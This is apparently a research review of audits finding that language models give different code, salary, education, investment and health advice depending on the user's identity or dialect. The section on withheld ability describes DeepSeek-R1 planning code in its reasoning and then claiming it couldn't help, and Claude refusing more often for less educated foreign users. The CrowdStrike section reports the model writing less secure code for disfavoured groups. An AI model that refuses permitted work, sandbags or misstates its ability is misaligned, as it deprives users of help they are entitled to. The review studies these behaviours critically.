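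One-sentence completions are a weak test of advice. The user has no problem to solve and nothing to lose from a poor answer. A fragment can have many good endings, but the similarity score is highest for the one closest to Wikipedia's. The differences were also tiny. Stating a Black identity instead of a white one lowered the score by 0.008, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The scores leave out refused requests, which tended to be the most controversial ones.

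Some completions changed with the user's identity in ways that matter little for accuracy. When the user said he was Black, one model finished a sentence about anarchism in Algeria and then wished him luck with his sales work.

### Code for groups that China disfavours

Errors in code can be harder to notice than wrong answers to science questions. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model released in January 2025. The security firm gave it 50 programming tasks and added a line to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The line was irrelevant to the task. The firm used 121 versions of the line and ran each task five times with each version, which produced 30,250 answers per model. A language model graded the answers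 for security flaws and identified flawed code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also graded.

When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security flaws. The figure was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

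The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. Two things changed at once, the place and the kind of system. Press coverage of the tests two months earlier, including midian182's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, put the rate of flaws at 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place named. If both figures come from the same tests, Tibet added only 4.4 points. Each version had 250 answers, so the standard error of that gap is at least

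√(0.228 × 0.772 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 3.9 points,

and chance could easily explain it. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, presumably from combining many versions, but it gives no size for these combined effects.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code. The company suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected its code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to bad behaviour on unrelated tasks.

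Other explanations are possible. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, DeepSeek's flaw rate was highest, at 42.1%, for requests on behalf of the Islamic State, and it refused 61% of such requests. Almost all governments oppose the Islamic State, so this result may reflect ordinary safety training. Code that mentions Tibet may also be rare or poor in the training text, or any unusual detail in a request may distract the model. CrowdStrike could have tested for distraction by including several politically neutral places, but the only one on its list was the United States.

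CrowdStrike sells security software, including products to protect companies that use AI, and advertises them in its report. The report doesn't name the two Western models used for comparison. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and other researchers can repeat the test on DeepSeek-R1 because the model is open. DeepSeek has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Misunderstanding, refusal and withheld ability

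A model can fail to give a user the correct answer because it misinterprets the question, refuses to answer, or gives a worse answer than it could have. A single accuracy score does not distinguish between these causes.

Misunderstanding probably explains part of the dialect gap, but not all of it. Lin and colleagues added spelling mistakes to the standard English problems until the text was as hard for the models to predict as AAE. The larger models still did better on the misspelled problems than on the AAE ones. Models scored higher on the AAE problems when told to rephrase each one in standard English before answering, but still lower than on the original standard English problems.

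Some models can also recognise the dialect well. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked models to find five grammatical features of AAE in transcripts of real interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 out of 1 when it reasoned first and 0.69 when it didn't. But it is much easier to spot a dropped "is" than to follow a logic puzzle, especially when the question names the feature. A more direct test would ask the model to restate each problem before solving it, and AAE speakers to check the restatement.

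Poole-Dayan and colleagues count refusals as errors in their accuracy figures. Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 percentage points lower for the five less educated users from Iran and China than with no biography. Its refusal rate for less educated foreigners was about 7 points higher. The two averages cover slightly different sets of users, but they suggest that more than half of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals.

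A model can also refuse a task it is able to do. CrowdStrike found that when DeepSeek-R1 was asked to write code for Falun Gong, it sometimes drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning, including pieces of the program, and then replied that it couldn't help.

It is harder to show that a model gave a *wrong* answer to a question it could answer correctly. One correct answer without a biography and one wrong answer with it could be chance. The model would have to be right almost every time for one user and wrong much more often for another, on a question it clearly did not misread. Claude's 26-point drop on science questions for the less educated Iranian probably includes such cases, because Claude was nearly always right without a biography and the questions were in standard English. The dialect tests changed the wording of the question, so a wrong answer there is weaker evidence that the model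 withheld a correct answer it could have given.

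## Advice on pay, careers and education

Questions about pay have no single correct answer, but researchers can compare the salaries a model suggests to different users. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* tested four models from 2024 and found that equal accuracy does not guarantee equal salary advice. In one experiment, the researchers told each model to take on an identity, such as a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee, and answer exam questions. Accuracy differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons, well below the 36 or so expected by chance. In another experiment, users stated their identity and asked what salary to request. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates.

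The best-known example is less reliable. The Next Web (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 told a woman to ask for a salary of $280,000 and a man to ask for $400,000. The paper's results do not cover o3, and a single pair of answers can differ by chance.

### Salary targets and negotiation priorities

The most detailed audit of recent models, by Born and colleagues, used 86,000 requests in total. They based the requests in their first study on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. Each request stated the user's gender and little else. Men got higher pay recommendations in all six combinations of job and age, and the average gap was $2,408 (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720).

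In the second study, which used names and pronouns instead, the gap averaged $5,820 across four models. That average depends heavily on the choice of models, since the gap was ten times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for Llama 3.3 70B. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of the recommendations. If the recommendations follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman 54% to 65% of the time, so two colleagues who compared their answers could easily miss the gap.

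The models also gave men more room to negotiate. Claude's recommended salary ranges were $60,596 wide on average for men and $53,704 for women.

The advice differed in what to negotiate for as well as how much. In the first study, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. Common benefits such as health insurance came up about equally often. For each of the 25 terms that the models ranked in the second study, Born and colleagues calculated an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the models tended to rank the term higher for women:

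| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

If a term had a 50% chance of ranking in the top half of a man's list, an odds ratio of 2.32 would give it a 70% chance on a woman's list, and a ratio of 0.61 would give it a 38% chance. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

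To test whether this pattern follows traditional gender roles, the researchers had 500 US adults rate how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the lower the models tended to rank it for men relative to women. The correlation was −0.71, with a wide confidence interval (−0.86 to −0.45) because there were only 25 terms. The differences are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, although the correlation doesn't show which stage of training produced them.

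One objection is that women may value flexibility more than men on average, in which case the models are predicting what users want. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is still discrimination. They also cite evidence that women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms differ less when people can see how much those terms reduce their long-term pay. The objection is even weaker for the salary target, because wanting flexible hours is no reason to ask for less money unless the user has offered to trade pay for flexibility.

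### Why other audits found smaller or opposite gaps

Several other audits found gaps of only a few per cent. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B play a hiring manager and set salaries for candidates with 320 different first names. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) asked four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 for an opening offer for a new manager at Google. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models read 2,484 résumés as a recruiter would and estimate a salary.

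| Audit | Advice for | Cue to gender | Other information | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | Employer | First name | Short biography | Men usually higher, by about 1% |
| Geiger and colleagues | Employee | "My pronouns are…" | Job, degree, university, internship | Men higher, by about 1% |
| Geiger and colleagues | Employer | "He" or "she" | The same | No consistent direction |
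| Kearney and colleagues | Employee | Earlier conversation | Job, company, city, education, experience | Women higher with Llama 3, by little more than $400 at most |
| Keita and colleagues | Employer | Name, title, pronouns, descriptions | Full résumé | Men higher, by 1% to 3% |

The choice of model could explain much of the disagreement. Born and colleagues sent the same requests to four models and found that the gap differed tenfold between them. Their models were newer than most of those in the other audits, but the requests also differed between audits, so these audits can't show whether gaps are growing or shrinking.

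Pay advice may also depend on whether the employee or their manager asks for it. When a new employee asked, all four versions of ChatGPT recommended higher pay for "he/him" than for "she/her", by $783 to $1,324 on average. When a manager asked about the same person, the gap ranged from $331 in men's favour to $551 in women's, and none of these differences met the researchers' strict standard for significance. But the employee announced their pronouns, while the manager only used "he" or "she", so the change in results may not be due to who was asking.

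The models recommended figures that were $326 to $2,356 higher on average for employees who gave "she/her" pronouns than for those who gave none. A woman using these old models would therefore not have got a higher recommendation by leaving out her gender.

The results of Nghiem and colleagues leave it unclear whether models rely less on stereotypes when given more information about a candidate. When the researchers added a biography to the name, the average gender gap fell from 1.13% to 0.73% for GPT-3.5 and from 3.75% to 1.17% for Llama 3. However, these averages appear to cover only the occupations with statistically significant gaps. The test with biographies had 20 times as many answers, so it could detect smaller gaps, which would lower the average. In the 16 occupations that the researchers compared with US earnings data, the average gap was larger with the biography, at 0.40% instead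 of 0.14% for GPT-3.5 and 1.01% instead of 0.42% for Llama 3.

The gap also remains when models are given a full résumé, although Keita and colleagues changed more than gender. A typical female version described an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version described a "technical" professional and "technical lead". They therefore also tested 300 résumés whose descriptions were identical in both versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior HR expert. Where detectable, this effect accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

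The one clear reversal in the table is Llama 3's higher recommendations for women. It came from a test that used real earlier conversations as the cue, and changing the cue can easily reverse a small gap.

Models can also favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 test of models as hiring managers, found that the models mostly rated women as more qualified and more hireable but recommended higher pay for men. An audit showing that models are more willing to hire women therefore doesn't contradict one showing that they recommend lower pay for women.

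### What a lower request could cost

None of these audits tracked users through an actual negotiation. How much a lower salary recommendation costs a user depends on what they ask for, how the employer responds and how long the difference in pay lasts.

Suppose a man and a woman each ask for exactly what a model recommends, and her figure is $5,820 lower, the average gap in the second study by Born and colleagues. The employer's offers reflect half of that difference, so she starts on $2,910 less. Both stay for 30 years and get a 3% raise every year. The difference in their pay grows to about $3,800 in the tenth year and $6,900 in the thirtieth. The total is

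$2,910 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $138,000.

It would be about $38,000 with Llama's gap of $1,594, and about $379,000 with Claude's gap of $15,915. Percentage raises widen the difference in dollars but leave it the same as a share of pay. If prices also rise by 3% a year, the $138,000 is worth about $87,000 in first-year dollars.

The true cost could be much lower, because many users will check a chatbot's figure against other sources and a move to a new employer may erase the difference. Asking for more can also backfire. Geiger and colleagues note that women and minorities often negotiate less aggressively because they face discrimination when they push hard. A lower request could be sensible for some women, but a good adviser would explain the risk and let the user decide.

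Born and colleagues point to decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation influence the result, so the advice plausibly matters. A direct test would have to observe what people do with it. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), participants wrote career plans with or without an AI assistant, and the researchers classified the jobs they named by the share of workers who are women. Researchers could adapt this design to negotiation by randomly giving participants the advice that a model wrote for a man or for a woman, then comparing the salaries they asked for and obtained.

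### Choosing a career or university

The jobs a model suggests can also affect a user's pay. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) includes a question from a team leader at the retailer Target who earned $23.50 an hour and asked what other jobs might pay well. In answers to questions like this, older models such as GPT-3.5 suggested more senior, better-paid and more technical jobs to men than to women. These are sample answers, so they don't show how often the models did this.

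University advice can vary with social class. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), a Mistral model recommended universities to "low-class" users that scored 41% lower on reputation than those it recommended to "high-class" users, for whom it favoured prestige over accessibility. The researchers point out that many universities offer scholarships, and a poorer student who never hears about top universities loses the chance to apply. A more affordable university may still be a sensible suggestion for someone worried about debt.

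Students also ask chatbots to check their work. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, users stated their gender, gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the results for women and men differed significantly, the model accepted the women's answers more often, even when they were wrong, so women would be less likely to find out about their mistakes.

For *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), researchers told six models to act as an experienced school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about a student. They wrote 900 case descriptions and changed only the label for the student, such as "low-income" or "Asian female", with plain "a student" as the control. This produced 243,000 answers. The results show how a model might influence a counsellor, but it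 could respond differently to a student who asked for advice directly.

Of 756 combinations of label, topic and level of detail, 111 (14.7%) differed significantly from the control after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Only about six of these should be false alarms. Social class had the most consistent effect. When the models knew nothing about the student except the label, the average scores on a four-point scale differed from the control by:

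| Topic | Low-income student | Affluent student |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning | −0.59 | +0.39 |
| College counselling | −0.42 | +0.47 |

Graduation planning shows the larger gap, but college counselling is better evidence that models advise some students to aim lower. The graduation planning score combines questions about the student's likely career, potential and chance of success, which all ask for an assessment rather than advice. A model could predict a harder path for a low-income student and still recommend an ambitious goal. College counselling is closer to advice because one of its three questions asks for a recommendation, on a scale from going straight to work to attending a good university.

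Other labels often raised scores. With no further information, African American women scored 0.37 points above the control in college counselling, and Asian women 0.36. When the description was vague and negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models rated nearly every labelled group higher than a student with no label.

Detailed information greatly reduced the bias, from an average size of 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. For labels based on social class, it fell from 0.31 with no information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. Adamczyk and colleagues used the same scale throughout, so their results are better evidence that information reduces bias than the salary tests with biographies are.

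A counsellor who has a student's records would therefore see less bias than the table suggests. A student who asks where to apply and says only that their family has little money may see more, but the study did not test such requests.

Bias again varied by model. GPT-5.2 had the least, with no significant difference for 13 of the 14 labels, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gaps by social class. More detail generally reduced bias, but DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students 0.29 points higher than the control when given average grades and attendance.

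### Differences in tone

Two users can get the same recommendations in a different tone. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 career questions to an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model every question eight times, each time as a different user who stated their age group, their gender and whether they were an immigrant or born in the US.

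Neither model refused any request. This rules out frequent refusals, but 30 answers per group are too few to rule out occasional ones. A model that refused 9% of a group's requests would still have about a 6% chance of answering all 30.

GPT-4 used hedging words such as "might" and "could" more often with younger men than with older women born in the US. The published averages are 0.73 and 0.40. The paper defines them as rates per 100 words, but they match 22 and 12 hedging words in 30 answers each, so the whole difference may be ten words. Llama's answers were less positive in tone for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

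These differences could easily be chance. The researchers compared 28 pairs of users on four measures for each model, 224 tests in all. About 11 would be significant at the 5% level even if identity had no effect. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and they describe the findings as exploratory. The lowest p-value in their tables is 0.012, but a Bonferroni correction for just one set of 28 pairs would require a value below 0.0018.

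With 30 questions, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take nearly 200 questions, or more after correcting for multiple tests. Even a confirmed difference in hedging would not show which group got worse advice, because a cautious answer is better when the right course is uncertain.

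## Advice on saving and investing

How people save and invest their pay also affects how much they end up with. Estimates of how many Americans ask AI about money range from a fifth, in a poll covered in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026), to about half, in industry surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). Most audits of this advice look at the equity share, the part of a user's savings that the model recommends holding in company shares or in funds that own them. Shares have historically earned more than bonds or cash, but they can lose value quickly. A lower equity share therefore means less risk and, on average, less wealth.

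### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write to a chatbot, describing their finances and asking how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest their savings. The researchers discarded responses that were too vague or looked machine-written, which left 952 people. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third gave a dollar amount.

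The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and live to 90 at most. For every year of each person's life, they:

1. picked a random survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in that respondent's prompts with the simulated person's own
2. sent the prompts to GPT-5.2, which answered in 200 words or fewer
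3. had a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turn the answer into dollar amounts to spend, to put in bonds, to put in diversified share funds and to put in riskier assets such as single companies or crypto
4. drew that year's raises, job losses and market returns from a model based on US data, and updated the person's income and savings

In one example, a 26-year-old took home $62,223 a year and had $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping an emergency fund, investing perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay and spending the rest without guilt. GPT-5 Mini turned this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for share funds.

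Most people would save and invest better if they followed the advice. A third of the respondents owned no shares, while nearly all the simulated people did. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, while virtually all the simulated people had more than that by the age of 30. The simulated people's equity share averaged about 65%, compared with about 30% for the respondents, and it fell after the age of 45, as standard theory recommends. So a group that gets worse advice than another may still gain by following it.

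These estimated benefits are for people who follow the advice exactly, every year, for decades. A single round of advice would have raised the respondents' average equity share by only about 5 percentage points. The advice also had faults that affected everyone. GPT-5.2 told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending by about half, even when they had plenty of savings. A more structured prompt reduced this problem.

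To compare groups, the researchers reran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time. Raises, job losses and market returns were the same in every run, so any gap had to come from the prompts and the model's answers to them.

| Prompts written by | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 2.9 points lower |
| People who got any of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 1.6 points lower |
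| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Total saving 4.3% lower |

The percentages come from the logarithm of wealth, so they don't line up exactly with the dollar amounts.

### Supply-side and demand-side gaps

A gap like the one between women and men can arise because the groups write different requests (a demand-side gap) or because the model answers the same request differently for each group (a supply-side gap). A counterfactual audit measures only the supply-side gap.

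Choukhmane and colleagues measured both. They took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, so that some of the women's prompts carried a man's label and some of the men's carried a woman's. Let y(w, l) be the average recommendation for prompts written by group w and labelled l, with M for men and W for women. Then

y(M, M) − y(W, W) = [y(M, M) − y(W, M)] + [y(W, M) − y(W, W)].

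The first bracket compares men's and women's prompts under the same label, so it is the demand-side gap. The second compares the same women's prompts under different labels, so it is the supply-side gap.

The recommendation in this case is the change in the share of savings held in diversified share funds in a single year. In percentage points, the result was

1.50 = 0.96 + 0.54.

The demand side therefore accounted for 64% of the gap and the supply side for 36%. Each part has a standard error of 0.15 points, so the supply-side share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The researchers also assumed that the label has the same effect whoever wrote the prompt. If "I am a woman" changed the advice more when added to men's prompts than to women's, the split would depend on which set of prompts they used to measure it.

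Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe products such as certificates of deposit, which pay a fixed rate of interest. Part of the gap in advice attributed to these differences in prompts could still come from the model inferring the writer's gender. Stating an identity does not always correct such an inference, so adding "I am a man" to a woman's prompt may not fully cancel its other cues.

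The split applies to one year of advice, not to the $60,000 gap in wealth. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey's summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributes a third of the wealth gap to the label, but the paper itself warns against this reading. Most respondents never stated their gender, so the prompts given to GPT-5.2 in the wealth simulation usually didn't include it.

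The researchers repeated the test with race, using labels such as "I am Black". A negative number means that the first group's prompts or label led to less money in diversified share funds:

| Comparison | Demand side | Supply side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
| Black and white | +0.66 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
| Asian and white | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

Stating a user's race made almost no difference to the advice. Prompts written by Black respondents led to slightly more money in share funds than prompts written by white respondents. But the standard error for both racial labels is 0.18 points, so the test could have missed an effect half the size of the one for gender. Developers may also have trained the model not to react when a user states their race. The researchers note that names and dialect could still affect the advice.

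No individual user could notice gaps of this size. When the researchers sent the same prompt to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The gender gap matters because it runs in the same direction year after year, while the random variation tends to cancel out.

### Other audits of investment advice

In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) measured how differently 33 models from five companies advise men and women by changing a single word in the prompt, "man" or "woman". On average, the models told women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds than men. The gap appeared across companies, model generations and levels of complexity, so it is not specific to GPT-5.2.

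A gap of 1.8 points is small but not trivial. If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, holding 1.8 points less in shares lowers the annual return by 0.018 × 5 = 0.09 points. Someone who saves the same amount every year for 40 years and earns 4.91% instead of 5% will end up with about 2% less.

Advice can change even when users don't state their gender. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent GPT-4 2,400 requests that implied gender only through stereotypically male or female professions. GPT-4 gave less risky and more patronising advice when the profession implied a woman. However, the professions also differ in pay and job security, so gender may not explain the whole difference.

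A comparison of seven chatbots in the *Journal of Financial Planning* found some much larger differences. Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini asked the free versions about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investing, changing only the race and gender of the head of the household. According to *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Quartz (2026) reported that DeepSeek told a household led by a Black man to put 75% of its portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for households led by a white man or a white woman.

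It is unclear who got the worse advice from DeepSeek, because the question specified that the investor had a low tolerance for risk, so 75% in bonds may well have been the more suitable answer. The differences did not always follow a stereotype, since Meta AI recommended the highest equity share to the household led by a Black man. If each figure comes from a single answer, some of the differences are due to chance. The two accounts also disagree about the retirement question. Peat writes that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year for everyone, while Quartz reports that two of them suggested 5% for some households.

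Recommended emergency savings also varied widely by chatbot, from $19,500 to $37,500, and Claude gave the highest figure to everyone.

### Gender and caste in India

Caste affects wealth and opportunity in India, but American audits cannot test for it. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, now an old model, to invented Indian users. For 1,404 of the answers, the descriptions of the users varied in gender, age, education, employment and type of area. For another 7,020, the descriptions also included caste, and for the remaining 23,310, they named one of 777 districts.

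GPT-4o also had to estimate each user's wealth, monthly income and savings, both before and after following the advice. Mahajan added the three together and called the sum total resources. In the first set of answers, the averages in rupees were:

| | Women | Men | Men higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 165,400 | 264,700 | 60.1% |
| After the advice | 263,600 | 386,900 | 46.8% |

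These figures are the model's guesses about people who do not exist, so there are no true values to check them against. The guesses for different Indian states closely track those states' economic output per person, but this does not show that the guessed gap between men and women is accurate.

About four-fifths of the final gap between men and women existed before the advice. GPT-4o estimated lower starting resources for women, then predicted that their resources would grow by 59%, compared with 46% for men. In rupees, men's predicted gain was still about a quarter larger. A few very high estimates also inflate the averages. The median after the advice was 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women, a gap of 20%.

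When the prompt named a district, the average gap after the advice fell to 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it has no information about location. But the drop may be due entirely to age. Every user in the district set was 25, while the first set covered ages 18 to 70 and had its largest gaps among the oldest users. Among 25-year-olds, the median gap was larger with a district (15.4%) than without one (6.7%).

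Mahajan used India's official caste categories. Estimated resources after the advice were 72,600 rupees lower for users in Other Backward Classes than for those in the General category, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribes. The average across this whole set was about 248,000 rupees. When the prompt did not mention caste, GPT-4o's estimates were about the same as for the General category.

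The advice itself is better evidence of unequal treatment than the estimates. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes in 34% of answers to General users and 74% of those to users from Scheduled Tribes. Mentioning schemes more often could be helpful, because some Indian schemes are reserved for disadvantaged groups. GPT-4o mentioned riskier investments, such as shares, in 50% of answers to General users and 44% of those to users from Scheduled Castes. In the district set, it mentioned riskier investments in 43% of answers to men and 34% of those to women.

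Mahajan also had a language model compare the answers to men and women, and it found bias in about 96% of the pairs in the first set. Human review of 200 random cases matched 97% of the model's verdicts. But such a high rate suggests that the model may count almost any difference as bias, as GPT-4o did when Eloundou and colleagues showed it the users' groups. Having the model compare two answers to the same user would show how often it does this.

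### Is a lower equity share worse advice?

A lower equity share is better advice for someone who dislikes risk or may need the money soon. In the simplest version of portfolio theory, the best equity share is

(μ − r) / (γσ²),

where μ − r is the extra return that an investor expects from shares over a safe asset, σ² is the variance of the return on shares, and γ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The equity share is inversely proportional to γ, so a 3% increase in γ is enough to lower it from 65% to about 63.2%, the size of Foltyn and Olsson's gap. If women dislike risk even slightly more than men on average, this gap could be a reasonable guess about a user who has not mentioned risk.

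A guess about a user's attitude to risk based on gender would still be poor for many individuals. Choukhmane and colleagues call gender a coarse signal and argue that a model should tell the user when it makes this kind of inference. The model could also ask how the user feels about risk.

If models use gender only as a stand-in for risk tolerance, the gap should disappear when the user states their risk tolerance. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes such a test, in which GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were each given the profiles of 1,000 invented clients, five times per profile. Every profile included the client's risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income, and a name that suggested their gender and ethnicity. For each client, the models chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares.

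Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the largest effects on how risky a portfolio the models chose. GPT 5.5 and Gemini showed no detectable gender gap, but Claude chose riskier portfolios for women than for men. The odds ratio was 1.44, so if a man had a 50% chance of getting a riskier portfolio, a woman with the same profile would have a 59% chance. Gemini chose somewhat safer portfolios for Black, Hispanic and Asian clients than for white ones.

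The evidence for both effects is weak. The analysis of each model appears to treat the five answers per client as independent, although between 83% and 92% of clients got the same answer all five times. If five answers contained no more information than one, the standard errors would be about 2.2 (√5) times as large, and neither effect would be significant. When the researchers ran Gemini once per client with its randomness set to zero, the ethnicity effect was in the same direction but was not significant.

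The other two models showed no gender gap, but that is not conclusive either, because a choice between portfolios 30 points apart can miss a small difference. Still, the results are consistent with models relying on gender mainly when they lack better information. Foltyn and Olsson likewise found that the gap shrank but did not disappear when the prompt included more information about the investor. The remaining gap is harder to defend as a guess about risk tolerance.

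Differences in circumstances could justify some of the gap. In Vereckey's article, Choukhmane says that advice should vary between men and women because their life expectancy and income risk differ. Women live longer on average, which is a reason to save more. But GPT-5.2 did not clearly tell women to save more. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the recommended saving rate by 1.76 points, with a standard error of 1.64. Income risk may better explain larger emergency funds. Chatterjee suggests that a chatbot may assume a man from a minority would take longer to find a new job. If a user with a secure job followed advice based on that assumption, he would keep extra money in cash for no good reason.

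The demand-side gap is easier to defend because the model responds to what users wrote. When a prompt mentioned the user's attitude to risk, GPT-5.2 lowered the equity share by about 2 percentage points on average, which may be what those users wanted. Wealth at 60 also doesn't measure the benefit of taking less risk, so the 4.1% gap overstates the loss for women who would choose a safer portfolio.

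But people can only ask about products they know. Respondents with lower financial literacy were also advised to put less of their money in shares, and someone who asks about certificates of deposit may never have heard of a diversified share fund. A good adviser would find out whether the user dislikes risk or doesn't know the alternatives. If the user doesn't know them, a model that follows the user's lead gives worse advice to the people who most need good advice.

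Human advisers have similar problems. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found that professional advisers strongly project their own portfolios onto their clients. In *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025) studied 27,000 meetings at a large German bank and found that advisers gave women more self-serving advice. Women were less likely than men to get a rebate on sales fees and more likely to be recommended the bank's own expensive funds. Surveys of clients and advisers suggested that advisers used gender as a proxy for how much a client knew about finance.

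## Advice on health and emotional distress

A chatbot that treats a patient's identity or way of writing as a sign of how ill they are can miss danger in someone who doesn't fit the usual picture of a patient, or raise a false alarm about someone who does. An unnecessary hospital visit wastes time and money, but staying home when care is needed can be fatal.

### Whether to seek care

Patients' messages vary in tone, spelling and punctuation, but these differences should not affect the care they need. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they change a model's advice. The study used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 questions paired with machine-written summaries of cancer patients, and left out conditions that depend on gender. The researchers edited each message in nine ways and sent every version to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a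 medical model called Palmyra-Med, all now old. The smaller Llama 3 model also labelled all the answers, recording whether each one recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

Advice can change between two runs of the same message, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. For the question of managing at home, the remaining effects of some of the edits, in percentage points, were:

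| Edit to the message | Advice changed | Advice wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The last column counts patients who needed more care according to clinicians, who judged 60% of the Reddit cases and 80% of the cancer cases. It counts errors in only one direction. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so about as many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that irrelevant wording makes advice unstable than that typos make advice worse overall.

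After most edits, the models changed their advice on whether to see a clinician more often for women than for men, and they more often wrongly told women not to go. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed.

Gourabathina and colleagues also had models diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, presented as simulated conversations and as written summaries. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every kind of edit, including a switch to capital letters. Such a uniform drop suggests that the models are fragile in general, more than that they are biased against a particular kind of patient.

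Doctors may also react to how a patient writes, so a fair test needs to compare them with the models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten physicians and showed each of them no more than one version of any case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with that answer 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. More dramatic language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, changes in tone hurt performance more than changes in gender.

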